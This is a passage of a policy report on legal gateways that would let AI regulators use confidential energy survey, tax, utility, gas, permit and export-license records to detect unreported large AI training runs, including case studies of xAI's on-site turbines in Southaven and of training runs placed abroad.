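CIPSEA, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection*, gives EIA little room to share survey answers with an AI regulator. An operator might report 250 GWh on the EIA form while a developer told the regulator that the same site had used only 105 GWh. An EIA statistician who noticed the difference and deliberately gave the regulator the operator's figure would commit a felony. EIA has also promised survey respondents directly that it will not disclose their answers "in identifiable form without your consent".

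Under the 1974 act, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) would have to give the figure to a federal AI regulator that asked for it. An older EIA statement on its electricity surveys describes a 1991 Justice Department opinion that the act requires EIA to give company data to any federal agency that requests it for official use, which could include enforcing federal law.

Companies have fought this kind of sharing before. The Energy Information Administration ordered 27 large energy companies to report their finances and operations for 1977 and 1978, and eight of them sued in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (D. Del. 1979). They lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in *Shell Oil Company v. Department of Energy* (1981), with Justice Lewis Powell dissenting. The Department of Energy had made 7,200 separate demands for data and would pass the answers to antitrust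 officials on request. Powell feared that those officials would obtain information that legal safeguards would have kept from them if they had asked the companies directly. His opinion isn't binding, but an AI developer's lawyers could make the same argument against sharing records with an AI regulator.

Both laws can also apply to the same form. The 1974 act lets the government compel answers from anyone engaged in "major energy consumption" and provides for subpoenas and inspections, while CIPSEA governs how the answers are handled. EIA could therefore make Form EIA-872 mandatory under the 1974 act and confidential under CIPSEA. An AI regulator would then get better national statistics but would not see any company's return.

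In a March letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Senator Josh Hawley asked EIA to require annual reports covering hourly consumption and the energy use of AI servers compared with ordinary cloud computing. They recommended that EIA publish the data. EIA (2026) replied that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after evaluating its pilots, but it did not commit to publishing individual answers.

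EIA can't easily change how survey answers may be used once the forms have gone out, because CIPSEA requires a statistical agency to tell the public before it collects data that it might use for nonstatistical purposes. If EIA collected the first answers in 2027 under a promise of statistical use, Congress could more safely open later surveys to regulators than that one. The current comment period is therefore a good time for anyone who wants regulatory access to ask for it.

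EIA could split the survey in two as a compromise. It could collect each site's operator, address and capacity on a short form under the 1974 act, with a clear notice that federal agencies may see it. More sensitive answers about servers and electricity use could stay on a statistical form. EIA already protects some surveys more than others, and its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2017) counted eleven that had statistical protection in 2016. The utility survey, Form EIA-861, is more open, so the new data center category that Congress ordered may reveal some large sites even if the compromise fails.

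Under EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026), approved researchers can still study the protected answers at EIA's headquarters after their employer signs an agreement and they complete training and promise not to disclose the data. EIA expects about 20 applicants a year. A researcher could use the site returns to find out how many data centers have enough electricity for a run of 10²⁶ operations, or how often a particular size limit would flag the wrong sites. Either result would help a regulator choose a threshold, but the researcher couldn't tell the regulator which sites had exceeded it.

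### Europe's confidential data center reports

The European Commission is in a different position because it already holds the equivalent European returns. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, the Commission and national governments must keep information on individual data centers confidential to protect their owners' commercial interests. The regulation doesn't make clear whether the Commission's energy officials, who run the database, may show a return to its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. The EU's general data protection law does little to settle this because it protects people rather than companies.

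A 1992 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice suggests how an AI regulator might be allowed to use records that another authority collected. Spain's competition authority wanted to use information about banks that the Commission had gathered under its own competition powers. The court held that the Spanish authority couldn't use it as evidence, but said officials didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia" about what they had read. They could take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation, and then gather evidence themselves.

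By the same logic, the AI Office might use a surprisingly large return as a reason to question a developer and then rely only on the developer's answers. The analogy is imperfect because the Spanish case depended on competition rules that limited how officials could use the data. A short amendment naming the AI Office as a permitted user would be safer.

### Tax secrecy in the United States

Tax secrecy means tax authorities may disclose a taxpayer's information only where a statute allows it. The American rule, section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, covers almost everything the IRS learns about a taxpayer, including whether it is auditing them. An official who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

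Section 6103 has dozens of exceptions. The IRS can share certain data with the Census Bureau for statistics, with state tax departments, and with agencies that run programs such as Medicare and student aid. If a judge approves, prosecutors can obtain a return for a federal criminal case that isn't about taxes. No exception mentions AI oversight. The criminal exceptions wouldn't help enforce California's compute threshold, because the threshold is part of a state law with civil penalties.

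Congress would have to add a new exception to tax confidentiality rules before an AI regulator could see a research credit claim or the findings of an IRS audit. It has added exceptions for other programs, but each one names the agency, the data and the purpose, so a general law directing agencies to cooperate on AI would probably not be enough.

State and county tax records have their own secrecy laws. Virginia forbids state and county tax officials to reveal what they learn about a company's property or business unless the law or a court permits it. Ohio has a similar rule for its tax department. The states with the most useful tax files on data centers have no compute thresholds. California, New York and Illinois, which do have them, can give an AI regulator access only to their own tax records, not to Loudoun County's equipment lists or Ohio's electricity tax returns.

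### What happened when immigration officers asked for tax data

A recent dispute shows how courts may treat a new use of tax records. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. They relied on an exception to tax confidentiality for federal criminal investigations unrelated to tax. To use it, an agency must supply each taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant to a specific investigation.

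Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked the IRS about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS gave it addresses for about 47,000 of them. In November a federal judge in Washington, DC, suspended the arrangement. She found that it probably broke the law, partly because ICE hadn't supplied proper addresses for many of the people it asked about. In February 2026 she concluded that the IRS had violated section 6103 more than 42,000 times.

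Another judge in the same courthouse had refused to block the agreement in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. The government could also rely on its reading of an existing exception, an advantage that an AI regulator lacks.

The dispute suggests that a gateway written for individual cases is poorly suited to bulk requests. A regulator that wanted to compare every large data center's equipment spending with its power use should ask Congress to authorize that comparison, rather than send the IRS 1,400 individual requests that all give the same reason.

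### Britain's rules for HMRC

British tax secrecy law is similar but shorter. Section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids HMRC officials to disclose information they hold in connection with their work, subject to listed exceptions. They can disclose it to carry out HMRC's own functions, for a criminal investigation, under a court order, or with the consent of the person it concerns. Section 19 makes it a crime to reveal, without authority, information that identifies a person or company, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

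The UK Supreme Court read the exception for HMRC's own functions narrowly in a 2016 case brought by Ingenious Media, an investment company. A senior tax official had spoken about the company to two journalists off the record, partly to improve HMRC's relations with the press, and the court held that this was unlawful. An official who told an AI regulator about a developer's research claim because sharing it seemed useful would face the same objection.

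Section 18 also allows disclosure that another statute permits, and Parliament has passed many such statutes. The Digital Economy Act 2017, for instance, lets named public bodies share data to combat fraud against the public sector. It restricts further disclosure and makes some breaches a crime. Britain doesn't yet have a compute threshold to enforce, but if it adopts one, the same bill can permit disclosure to the regulator.

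### Asking the developer or the data center instead

A regulator can avoid secrecy rules by demanding information from the company itself. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer of a general-purpose model to supply its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses or gives misleading answers.

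Article 91 of the AI Act would let the Commission ask a developer it already knows about for electricity bills, cloud invoices or job-scheduling logs, but not the developer's landlord, cloud company or utility. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission question both an online platform and other businesses that may reasonably be aware of relevant information. Similar wording in the AI Act would let the Commission check a developer's statements against a cloud company's invoice without opening any government file.

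President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from companies for national defense. The order required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It also required anyone who owned a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they weren't training a model on it.

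Until the Commerce Department set another figure, the cluster threshold applied to machines on a fast network in one data center with a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that speed in 16-bit format, drawing some 150 MW. A cluster of 32,500 H100s could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and fallen well below the threshold, although the developer would still have had to report the model.

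In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finished the rule. A future president could try the same route, but a reporting system built on the law would be as easy to abolish as to create. Critics argued that Congress had meant the law for defense supplies rather than general oversight of AI, and most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

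A developer could also consent to sharing its records, since tax secrecy doesn't stop a taxpayer from sharing its own return. American mortgage lenders routinely rely on this kind of consent. A borrower signs a form, and the IRS sends the lender a transcript to compare with the income the borrower declared. An AI law could require developers above a certain size to authorize a similar check of their tax and electricity records. The regulator would receive the figures directly from the IRS or the utility, so the developer couldn't edit them.

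Requiring companies to consent to the release of their records would work best for known developers, since someone hiding a training run wouldn't sign a consent form. The regulator might still be unable to get survey data protected by the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), because it isn't clear that a company gives "informed consent" under the act if the law punishes it for refusing.

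### What a gateway would have to specify

A gateway for finding unreported runs would have to let a regulator see records on companies it doesn't yet suspect. The Sacramento and immigration cases suggest that lawmakers should describe such a search in detail. One possible design for the United States follows.

| Item | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding unreported training runs and checking developers' reports |
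| Size threshold | Data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment |
| Records | Account holder, address, interval readings and declared equipment costs |
| Recipients | A named unit of the AI regulator, with no further disclosure except to a court |
| Retention | Two years, or until an open inquiry ends |
| Penalties | Fines for holders who refuse, prison for officials who leak |

A 1 MW power threshold would cover the same sites as Form EIA-872. A smaller site would need roughly a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, even with Rubin chips in 8-bit format. To give the same assurance for the 10²⁵-operation threshold, a European gateway would need a power threshold nearer 0.1 MW. That would cover many small data centers, so the Commission might reasonably accept a higher power threshold and miss some small runs.

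Instead of sending every record continuously, the utility could send the regulator a list of qualifying sites once a quarter, with monthly totals. The regulator would request interval readings only for sites whose consumption didn't match what it already knew, and tax records only after that. Most companies' detailed data would stay with the utility and the tax authority. Each request for more detail would need a stated reason, which would give the company something specific to contest, as *Patel* requires.

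Public records laws are one reason the choice of recipient matters. If a state regulator receives a utility's readings and the state has no exemption for them, a journalist or competitor may be able to obtain them through a records request. The gateway should therefore exempt the data from public disclosure, except perhaps in totals. It could also require the regulator to publish how many sites it looked at each year and how many inquiries followed. Section 6103 already requires the IRS to keep records of many of its disclosures and report on them to Congress.

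Two years of retention would cover a run and the delay before an annual tax return arrives. It wouldn't always be long enough for an IRS audit, which can end four years after the run. Lawmakers could let the regulator keep a site's annual total for longer and delete the interval readings, which reveal more about how the company works.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the regulator may use the records as evidence or only as a reason to investigate. Using them only as leads would hinder the regulator very little, since it would need logs or witnesses to prove its case anyway. It would also make the gateway easier to defend in court, because no company would be fined based on data it had supplied for another purpose.

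### Whether companies would report less honestly

Statistical agencies object to reuse because they depend on respondents' cooperation. When Congress passed CIPSEA, it found that declining trust in promises of confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Opponents of the immigration agreement similarly warned that immigrants would stop filing tax returns if the IRS passed their addresses to ICE. A developer that expected an AI regulator to read its survey answers might understate its electricity use or describe training as inference.

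The usual reply to the concern that sharing records would make companies report less honestly is that the law requires them to file and penalizes lying, and for tax this is a good reply. A worker paid in cash may be able to stay out of the tax system, but a company that hid its servers would lose deductions and risk being exposed by its suppliers' records. It is more likely to give up optional tax reliefs or describe its research less fully.

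The reply is weaker for surveys. EIA has inspection powers under the 1974 act, but it has little reason to send someone to a data center to check a statistical answer. If an operator declared 20 percent training when the true figure was 40, few outsiders could contradict it. If regulators used those answers, the operators with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to misreport, and energy planners would also get worse data.

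Utility readings are much less prone to misreporting, because a data center can't lower them by filling in a form differently. Lawmakers could therefore leave Form EIA-872 as a statistical survey and authorize the sharing of utility records first, then add tax records for the smaller number of sites where the regulator has questions about the electricity figures.

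## Data centers that generate their own power

Utility records are of little use if a site's electricity never passes through a utility's meter. Some of the largest AI data centers now run on their own power plants, and the AI developer xAI has assembled the biggest of these on the Tennessee-Mississippi border. An AI regulator would have to turn to gas companies and air pollution agencies to find out how much power such a site uses.

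### How on-site generation works

Most of these plants run on natural gas, which would fuel more than 80 percent of the on-site generation that data center companies have announced, according to S&P Global. A gas turbine burns the gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Reciprocating engines burn it in cylinders, much as a car engine burns gasoline. Each engine produces only a few megawatts, so a large site may need hundreds. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. A data center can also get power through a private line from a neighboring power plant.

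A site that generates all its own power has no electricity bill, and no supplier reports its consumption on an electricity tax return. If it also has no grid connection, it won't appear in a grid operator's register of large loads. NERC's proposed register, for example, covers only sites that connect at 60 kilovolts or more.

Many sites combine their own power with grid power, so their utility bills understate how much power they use. If a site uses 50 MW and generates 30 MW itself, the utility bills it for only 20 MW. A regulator who estimated the site's computing operations from that bill would get 40 percent of the true figure. Regulators therefore can't rule out a large training run based on a low bill unless they have checked the site for generators.

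### How much there is, and why

In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas, who runs the energy-project tracking company Cleanview, identified 59 American data centers with plans for about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. As of mid-2026, only about 2 gigawatts were running, at four projects, and xAI had about 1.5 gigawatts of that. At full output, the four projects would equal about a tenth of the average load of all US data centers in 2023.

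Other counts of planned capacity are higher. In March, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the world total at about 114 gigawatts planned and 2 running. In August, Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 gigawatts of American gas plants in development for data centers, with 16.9 under construction. That count includes plants dedicated to data centers as well as those behind the meter, which may explain part of the difference. Martos warns that it is nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance.

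Developers who generate their own power usually do so to start operating sooner. Thomas reports that connecting a data center to the grid in Northern Virginia can take seven years, and that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 50 MW site loses at least $500 million for every year it waits. Developers will accept inefficient generators to avoid such a delay, even without another motive such as secrecy.

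On-site power also suits training better than inference. A developer can save a training run's progress and resume after a power failure, but a failure during inference immediately interrupts service to customers. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the builder installed gas turbines so that large training runs could begin before the full grid connection was ready. On-site plants may therefore supply a larger share of the electricity used for the biggest training runs than of the electricity used by data centers in general.

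Many companies treat their generators as temporary. Meta's data center in El Paso will operate without a grid connection for its first five years and may connect later. At such sites, utility records arrive late, possibly after several training runs.

### The turbines in Southaven

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026, trains its Grok models at a data center in Memphis called Colossus 2. The company didn't want to wait for enough grid power, so it installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

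In July 2025 xAI asked Mississippi's environmental regulator about using trailer-mounted turbines. Whitlock (2025) replied for the agency in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* that the turbines needed no air permit as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. According to Rozier's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, the state had no way to measure the plant's emissions without permits. The agency also said xAI didn't have to tell it when more turbines arrived.

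The public learned the number of turbines in stages.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | State regulator |
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | Emails released under a public records request |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Reuters, from regulators' correspondence |
| End of July 2026 | 69 | State order |

The May figure came from lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights group, in a lawsuit over the missing permits. WIRED's *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* describes a spreadsheet among the emails that appears to list each turbine's capacity in megawatts. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that xAI's last public figure was still the 27 from January. The total of 69 comes from the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed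 Order*, which the company signed.

By then the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At full output, it would take two and a half days to generate the 105 GWh needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s. From the plant's capacity, an AI regulator would have known that the site mattered, even though it doesn't show how much power the chips used.

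xAI also applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which made more information public. The NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* could name the applicant, the total capacity of about 1,200 MW and the data center that the turbines would serve. The applicant was an affiliate called MZX Tech, so a regulator searching the permit files for "xAI" might have missed it. The state approved the permit in March and upheld it in November, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reported.

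*SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (Hardiman, 2026) reported that the July order set dates for retiring the temporary turbines and that the company agreed to emissions monitoring. On December 1, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the data center had connected to the regional grid and added nearly a gigawatt of demand. A utility now has interval readings for the site, about sixteen months after the state agreed to the first turbines.

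Much of this became public because the turbines were loud and polluting and the neighbors had lawyers. A quieter, cleaner plant might attract less attention. Fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than turbines, Thomas reports, and Oracle chose them for a site in New Mexico partly because residents opposed the original gas turbines. Officials also don't always provide information when asked. For *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, Harress (2026) asked the company, eight city officials and the state regulator about a previously unreported site, and none of them provided answers.

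### Records that remain

A data center with its own power plant still leaves records with other companies and agencies. The thresholds below are for the United States.

| Record | Smallest plant covered | Delay | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas meter | Any customer | About a day | Volume of gas, account holder |
| Air permit | Depends on possible emissions | Should precede construction | Applicant, address, equipment |
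| Continuous emissions monitoring | Generally generators above 25 MW that produce power for sale | About a month after each quarter | Hourly output and fuel use |
| Form EIA-860 | 1 MW per site, if connected to the grid | Early the next year | Owner, location, each generator's capacity |
| Form EIA-923 | 1 MW per site, if connected to the grid | Monthly for some plants, yearly for others | Fuel burned, electricity generated |
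| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of computing equipment | The next year | Questions not yet settled; the pilots asked about energy sources |

EIA publishes most of what individual power plants report on Forms EIA-860 and EIA-923, so an AI regulator could look up a data center's generators without needing a legal gateway. It couldn't see the same site's answers on Form EIA-872, which are confidential. But the two generator forms leave out plants with no grid connection, and several of the largest planned sites would not be connected to the grid.

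Emissions monitoring records would be the most useful of these, because the federal data are public and give each generating unit's hourly output. But a data center that generates power only for itself sells no electricity, so the federal rules may not apply to it.

Whether a power plant needs an air permit depends on how much it pollutes, not how many megawatts it can generate. The main federal thresholds are 100 or 250 tons a year of a pollutant, depending on the program, and states usually require permits for smaller sources too. A 50 MW turbine plant with ordinary low-emission burners could emit around 200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but catalytic controls would cut that to about 20. The permits often list turbine models and capacities, which Thomas used to identify equipment that companies hadn't announced.

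Permits can also lag behind construction. Mississippi alleges that a subsidiary of the same company began building a data center in Southaven before it had the necessary water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). A 2025 Ohio law lets officials approve on-site plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. Officials still receive an application, but residents and journalists may not hear of it.

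### The gas for a 50 MW run

A run that draws 50 MW for 90 days uses 108 GWh of electricity. A turbine that is 35 percent efficient would need 309 GWh of gas to generate it (108 ÷ 0.35). That is about 1.05 million MMBtu, the unit in which American gas companies usually bill, or roughly a billion cubic feet. The turbine would burn 11 million cubic feet a day, enough to supply more than 60,000 average American homes.

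The gas company's meter at the site boundary would record all of the gas. To estimate how much electricity that gas generated, the regulator needs to know the turbine's efficiency. If the regulator knows only that it is between 30 and 40 percent, 309 GWh of gas would have produced between 93 and 123 GWh of electricity. That error is much smaller than the error from not knowing the chips' number format, and an air permit that names the turbine model would reduce it further.

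The gas account may not be in the data center company's name, because these companies often pay a specialist to build and run the generators. The energy company Williams is doing this for Meta in Ohio, and VoltaGrid will do it for Oracle in Texas. In such cases, the regulator would have to trace the gas from the power company to the data center, and from there to whoever was training the model.

Interstate gas pipelines must publicly post the volumes that customers have scheduled at each delivery point, usually several times a day. If a data center's plant has its own delivery point on such a pipeline, anyone can follow its approximate gas use online. Pipelines that operate within a single state generally don't have to post these volumes. This gap matters most in Texas, which has a large network of intrastate pipelines and 77 of the 189 gigawatts that Martos counted.

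A developer could avoid the gas network by burning diesel, but the fuel deliveries would be hard to hide. Harress describes a 3 MW diesel generator that burns 5,600 gallons in about 27 hours. At that rate, a three-month run at 50 MW would need about 7.5 million gallons, or ten tanker trucks a day.

### Taxes on power that nobody sells

A data center in the European Union that generates its own power may appear in the tax authority's records for the first time as a result. The Energy Taxation Directive treats anyone who produces electricity for their own use as a distributor, so the producer normally has to declare and pay the electricity tax. Gas used to generate the electricity is usually exempt, because the electricity is taxed instead. Member states may exempt small producers from the electricity tax if the fuel is taxed.

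A 50 MW data center with its own turbines would thus declare its 108 GWh under its own name, whereas a supplier would have combined that amount with other customers' use. At the EU's minimum business rate, the tax would be only €54,000. To buy its gas untaxed, the data center might also have to show how it used the gas, which would give the tax office a second figure to compare with the declared electricity.

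Ohio's kilowatt-hour tax, by contrast, doesn't apply to electricity that a user generates and consumes on the same site, so a data center that owns its turbines has no return to file. If another company owns the plant and sells the power to the data center, the statute appears to make one of them liable for the tax, so the state may receive a return.

Fuel taxes fill little of this gap in the United States. Federal excise taxes apply mainly to motor fuel and don't cover natural gas that a company burns in a stationary plant. Ohio taxes gas distributors on each thousand cubic feet they deliver, but their quarterly returns report totals rather than deliveries to individual customers.

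### A certified meter on every large generator

A government could fill the gap in electricity records by requiring a certified meter, accurate enough for billing, at every large generator. The owner would register the meter and send its interval readings to a public body. Operators already measure their generators' output to run them, so most of the extra work would be in certification and reporting.

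The rule would give a regulator a direct measurement of kilowatt-hours, without assumptions about efficiency, and would cover plants with no grid connection. xAI would have had to register each of the 19 turbines it added in Southaven between late March and early May before switching it on. The state instead learned of them in the week it disclosed the new total.

The size limit should apply to a site's combined capacity. Meta's El Paso plant will have 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each, so a limit of 1 MW per generator would miss all 366 MW. The rule should also cover generators on trailers, or companies would have a reason to keep their generators on trailers to avoid it.

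An owner might still run an unmetered generator, but the site's gas bill would help reveal it. If a site bought 309 GWh of gas and its meters recorded only 60 GWh of electricity, its turbines would appear to convert just 19 percent of that energy into electricity, which is implausibly low for equipment in good condition.

### Two trailers for three months

Southaven's turbines are visible from the air and audible in nearby homes, so generating power on site can't hide a data center like that. A developer would have a better chance of hiding a single 50 MW training run. According to Thomas, GE Vernova sells a 35 MW turbine on a trailer and says it can install one in 14 days. Two of them would power the run and could be gone within four months.

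Under Mississippi's reading of its rules in 2025, those trailers would have needed no air permit. A federal lawsuit is testing that reading, and *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reported that a judge had let the case go ahead. If the site had no grid connection, the developer would also have no electricity bill and no EIA generator forms to file.

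But the gas company would still have metered a billion cubic feet of gas at an address where it may have delivered little or none the year before. Its readings should be about as reliable as an electric utility's. The servers would also remain on the owner's property tax return, with no electricity bill to match them. For a run of this size, the main effect of on-site power is that a gas company holds the evidence instead of an electric utility, and a legal gateway written for electric utilities wouldn't cover it. Lawmakers could close much of that gap by extending the gateway to gas suppliers and to anyone who operates a large generator.

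## Training runs placed abroad

Lawmakers can extend a legal gateway to domestic gas suppliers, but not to a foreign power company. A developer in California can train a model in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi without using any electricity from an American utility.

### Why the records stop at the border

Utilities keep meter readings for the places they serve, and electricity taxes apply to power supplied or used within a country's territory. If the servers are in Johor, Malaysia's main data center hub, the utility Tenaga Nasional has the readings, and no American or European tax office can tax the electricity. American counties can't charge property tax on the servers either.

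Training is easier to move than most industries. The imaginary model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte in 16-bit numbers, and its 10 trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, a developer could send the text abroad in nine hours and bring the finished model back in under 15 minutes. Distance matters less for training than for inference, because no customer is waiting for an answer.

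Moving a training run abroad removes evidence but leaves the developer's legal duties unchanged. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market wherever they were trained, and most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps the technical documentation available to the Commission. The Commission already faces this loss of evidence routinely, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the models above its threshold.

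### Large AI sites in the Gulf and Malaysia

| Site | Owner or lead company | Capacity | Partners and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | 1 GW under construction; first 200 MW due in 2026 | OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia, Cisco |
| UAE-US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | G42 | 5 GW planned | American technology companies |
| Humain's sites, Saudi Arabia | Humain, backed by the state's Public Investment Fund | Over 6 GW planned as of September 2026 | xAI, which announced a 500 MW project in November 2025 |
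| All Malaysian data centers | Many, including Google, Amazon and YTL | About 2.5 GW of demand expected in 2027 | American cloud companies, Chinese AI companies |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the Abu Dhabi campus under an agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments. G42 is an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

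In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the first phase of the campus would go ahead but that officials would probably spread the rest over several locations, perhaps with some facilities underground. The public didn't know where Stargate UAE was until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show it. Humain says its plans are on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

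Malaysia has many more owners. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reported that the energy ministry expects data centers to account for 11 percent of the country's 22.5 GW of demand in 2027. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would draw 49 MW, about 2 percent of the data centers' share.

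The companies using a Malaysian data center can be hard to identify. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. If YTL held the utility account, the electricity bill would name neither Speedmatrix nor Alibaba.

### What the home country can still see

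Governments collect records on their companies' foreign operations, mainly to stop them from shifting profits abroad. Export controls on chips produce another set.

| Record | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a foreign subsidiary | Country and company address | Value of buildings and equipment |
| Country-by-country report | Country only | Total tangible assets and employees |
| Transfer pricing file | Often the site | Operating costs, sometimes including electricity |
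| Cloud invoice | Usually the region | Accelerator type and hours |
| Chip export license | Buyer's and user's addresses | Number and model of chips |

An American company that controls a foreign one files Form 5471 with its own tax return. The form includes the subsidiary's address, line of business and balance sheet. The address may be that of an office in Kuala Lumpur rather than the subsidiary's data center.

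Large multinational groups also file a country-by-country report. The revenue threshold is $850 million in the United States and €750 million in most other countries. For each country, the report lists the group's total revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets. A data center can stand out because it is worth so much and employs so few people. A group with $2.6 billion of tangible assets and 80 employees in Malaysia probably owns a data center there. At $40,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, that sum would buy 65,000 accelerators with a load of about 98 MW. The estimate is too high if the group spent much of the money on buildings, and too low if the servers have already lost much of their book value. Governments have agreed to use these reports only to assess tax risks and compile economic statistics.

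Transfer pricing files are more detailed. Related companies must charge each other roughly what unrelated ones would, and the files record how they set the price. A parent might pay its Malaysian subsidiary the cost of running a data center plus 8 percent. An auditor who checked those costs could find $50 million a year for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 500 GWh, or an average load of 57 MW. American companies don't file this documentation with their returns, but they risk penalties if they can't produce it within 30 days of an IRS request.

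A developer that rents from an unrelated cloud company has no subsidiary to report. It deducts the rent as a business expense, and its tax return doesn't normally show which country the machines were in. The invoice usually lists the country, the accelerator type and the hours. At $3 an hour, the 70 million H100-hours in a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $210 million. Wasil and colleagues suggested having banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, but a flag on foreign payments could miss this rental, because the developer may pay the cloud company's American branch for machines in Johor, Malaysia.

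### Export licenses for chips

Export licenses are the best of these records for estimating size, because the application gives the number and model of chips. An AI regulator could calculate the chips' peak speed from that without any electricity data.

US license requirements now cover more of the important host countries. On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau, which administers US export controls, considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted. The rule also restored earlier license requirements for a group of countries including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

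In the five newly added countries, American-owned companies don't need a license if the exporter files reports on the shipments. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) noted that this could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators. The shipment reports may therefore matter more to an AI regulator than the licenses when an American developer trains abroad.

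These controls previously did not cover renting chips. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau said providing computing power over a network was not an export. The November rule requires a license for chips going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

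The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. They would draw just over 1 MW and need more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers almost any Chinese company's cluster large enough to matter under a compute threshold, but a European or American developer can rent the same machines without triggering it.

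The rule could still help identify those developers, because data centers must check who owns their customers. An operator in Johor should therefore have better records of its tenants' parent companies than the utility does. An American AI regulator might also find export files easier to obtain than tax returns, since several federal departments already review license applications. But a license shows only where the chips were supposed to go, and smuggled chips may end up somewhere else.

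### Why tax treaties would seldom help

Tax authorities can ask their foreign counterparts for records. Most of the treaties that let them do so follow Article 26 of the Model Tax Convention, a template published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A separate agreement, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, works in a similar way and has more than 140 participating jurisdictions.

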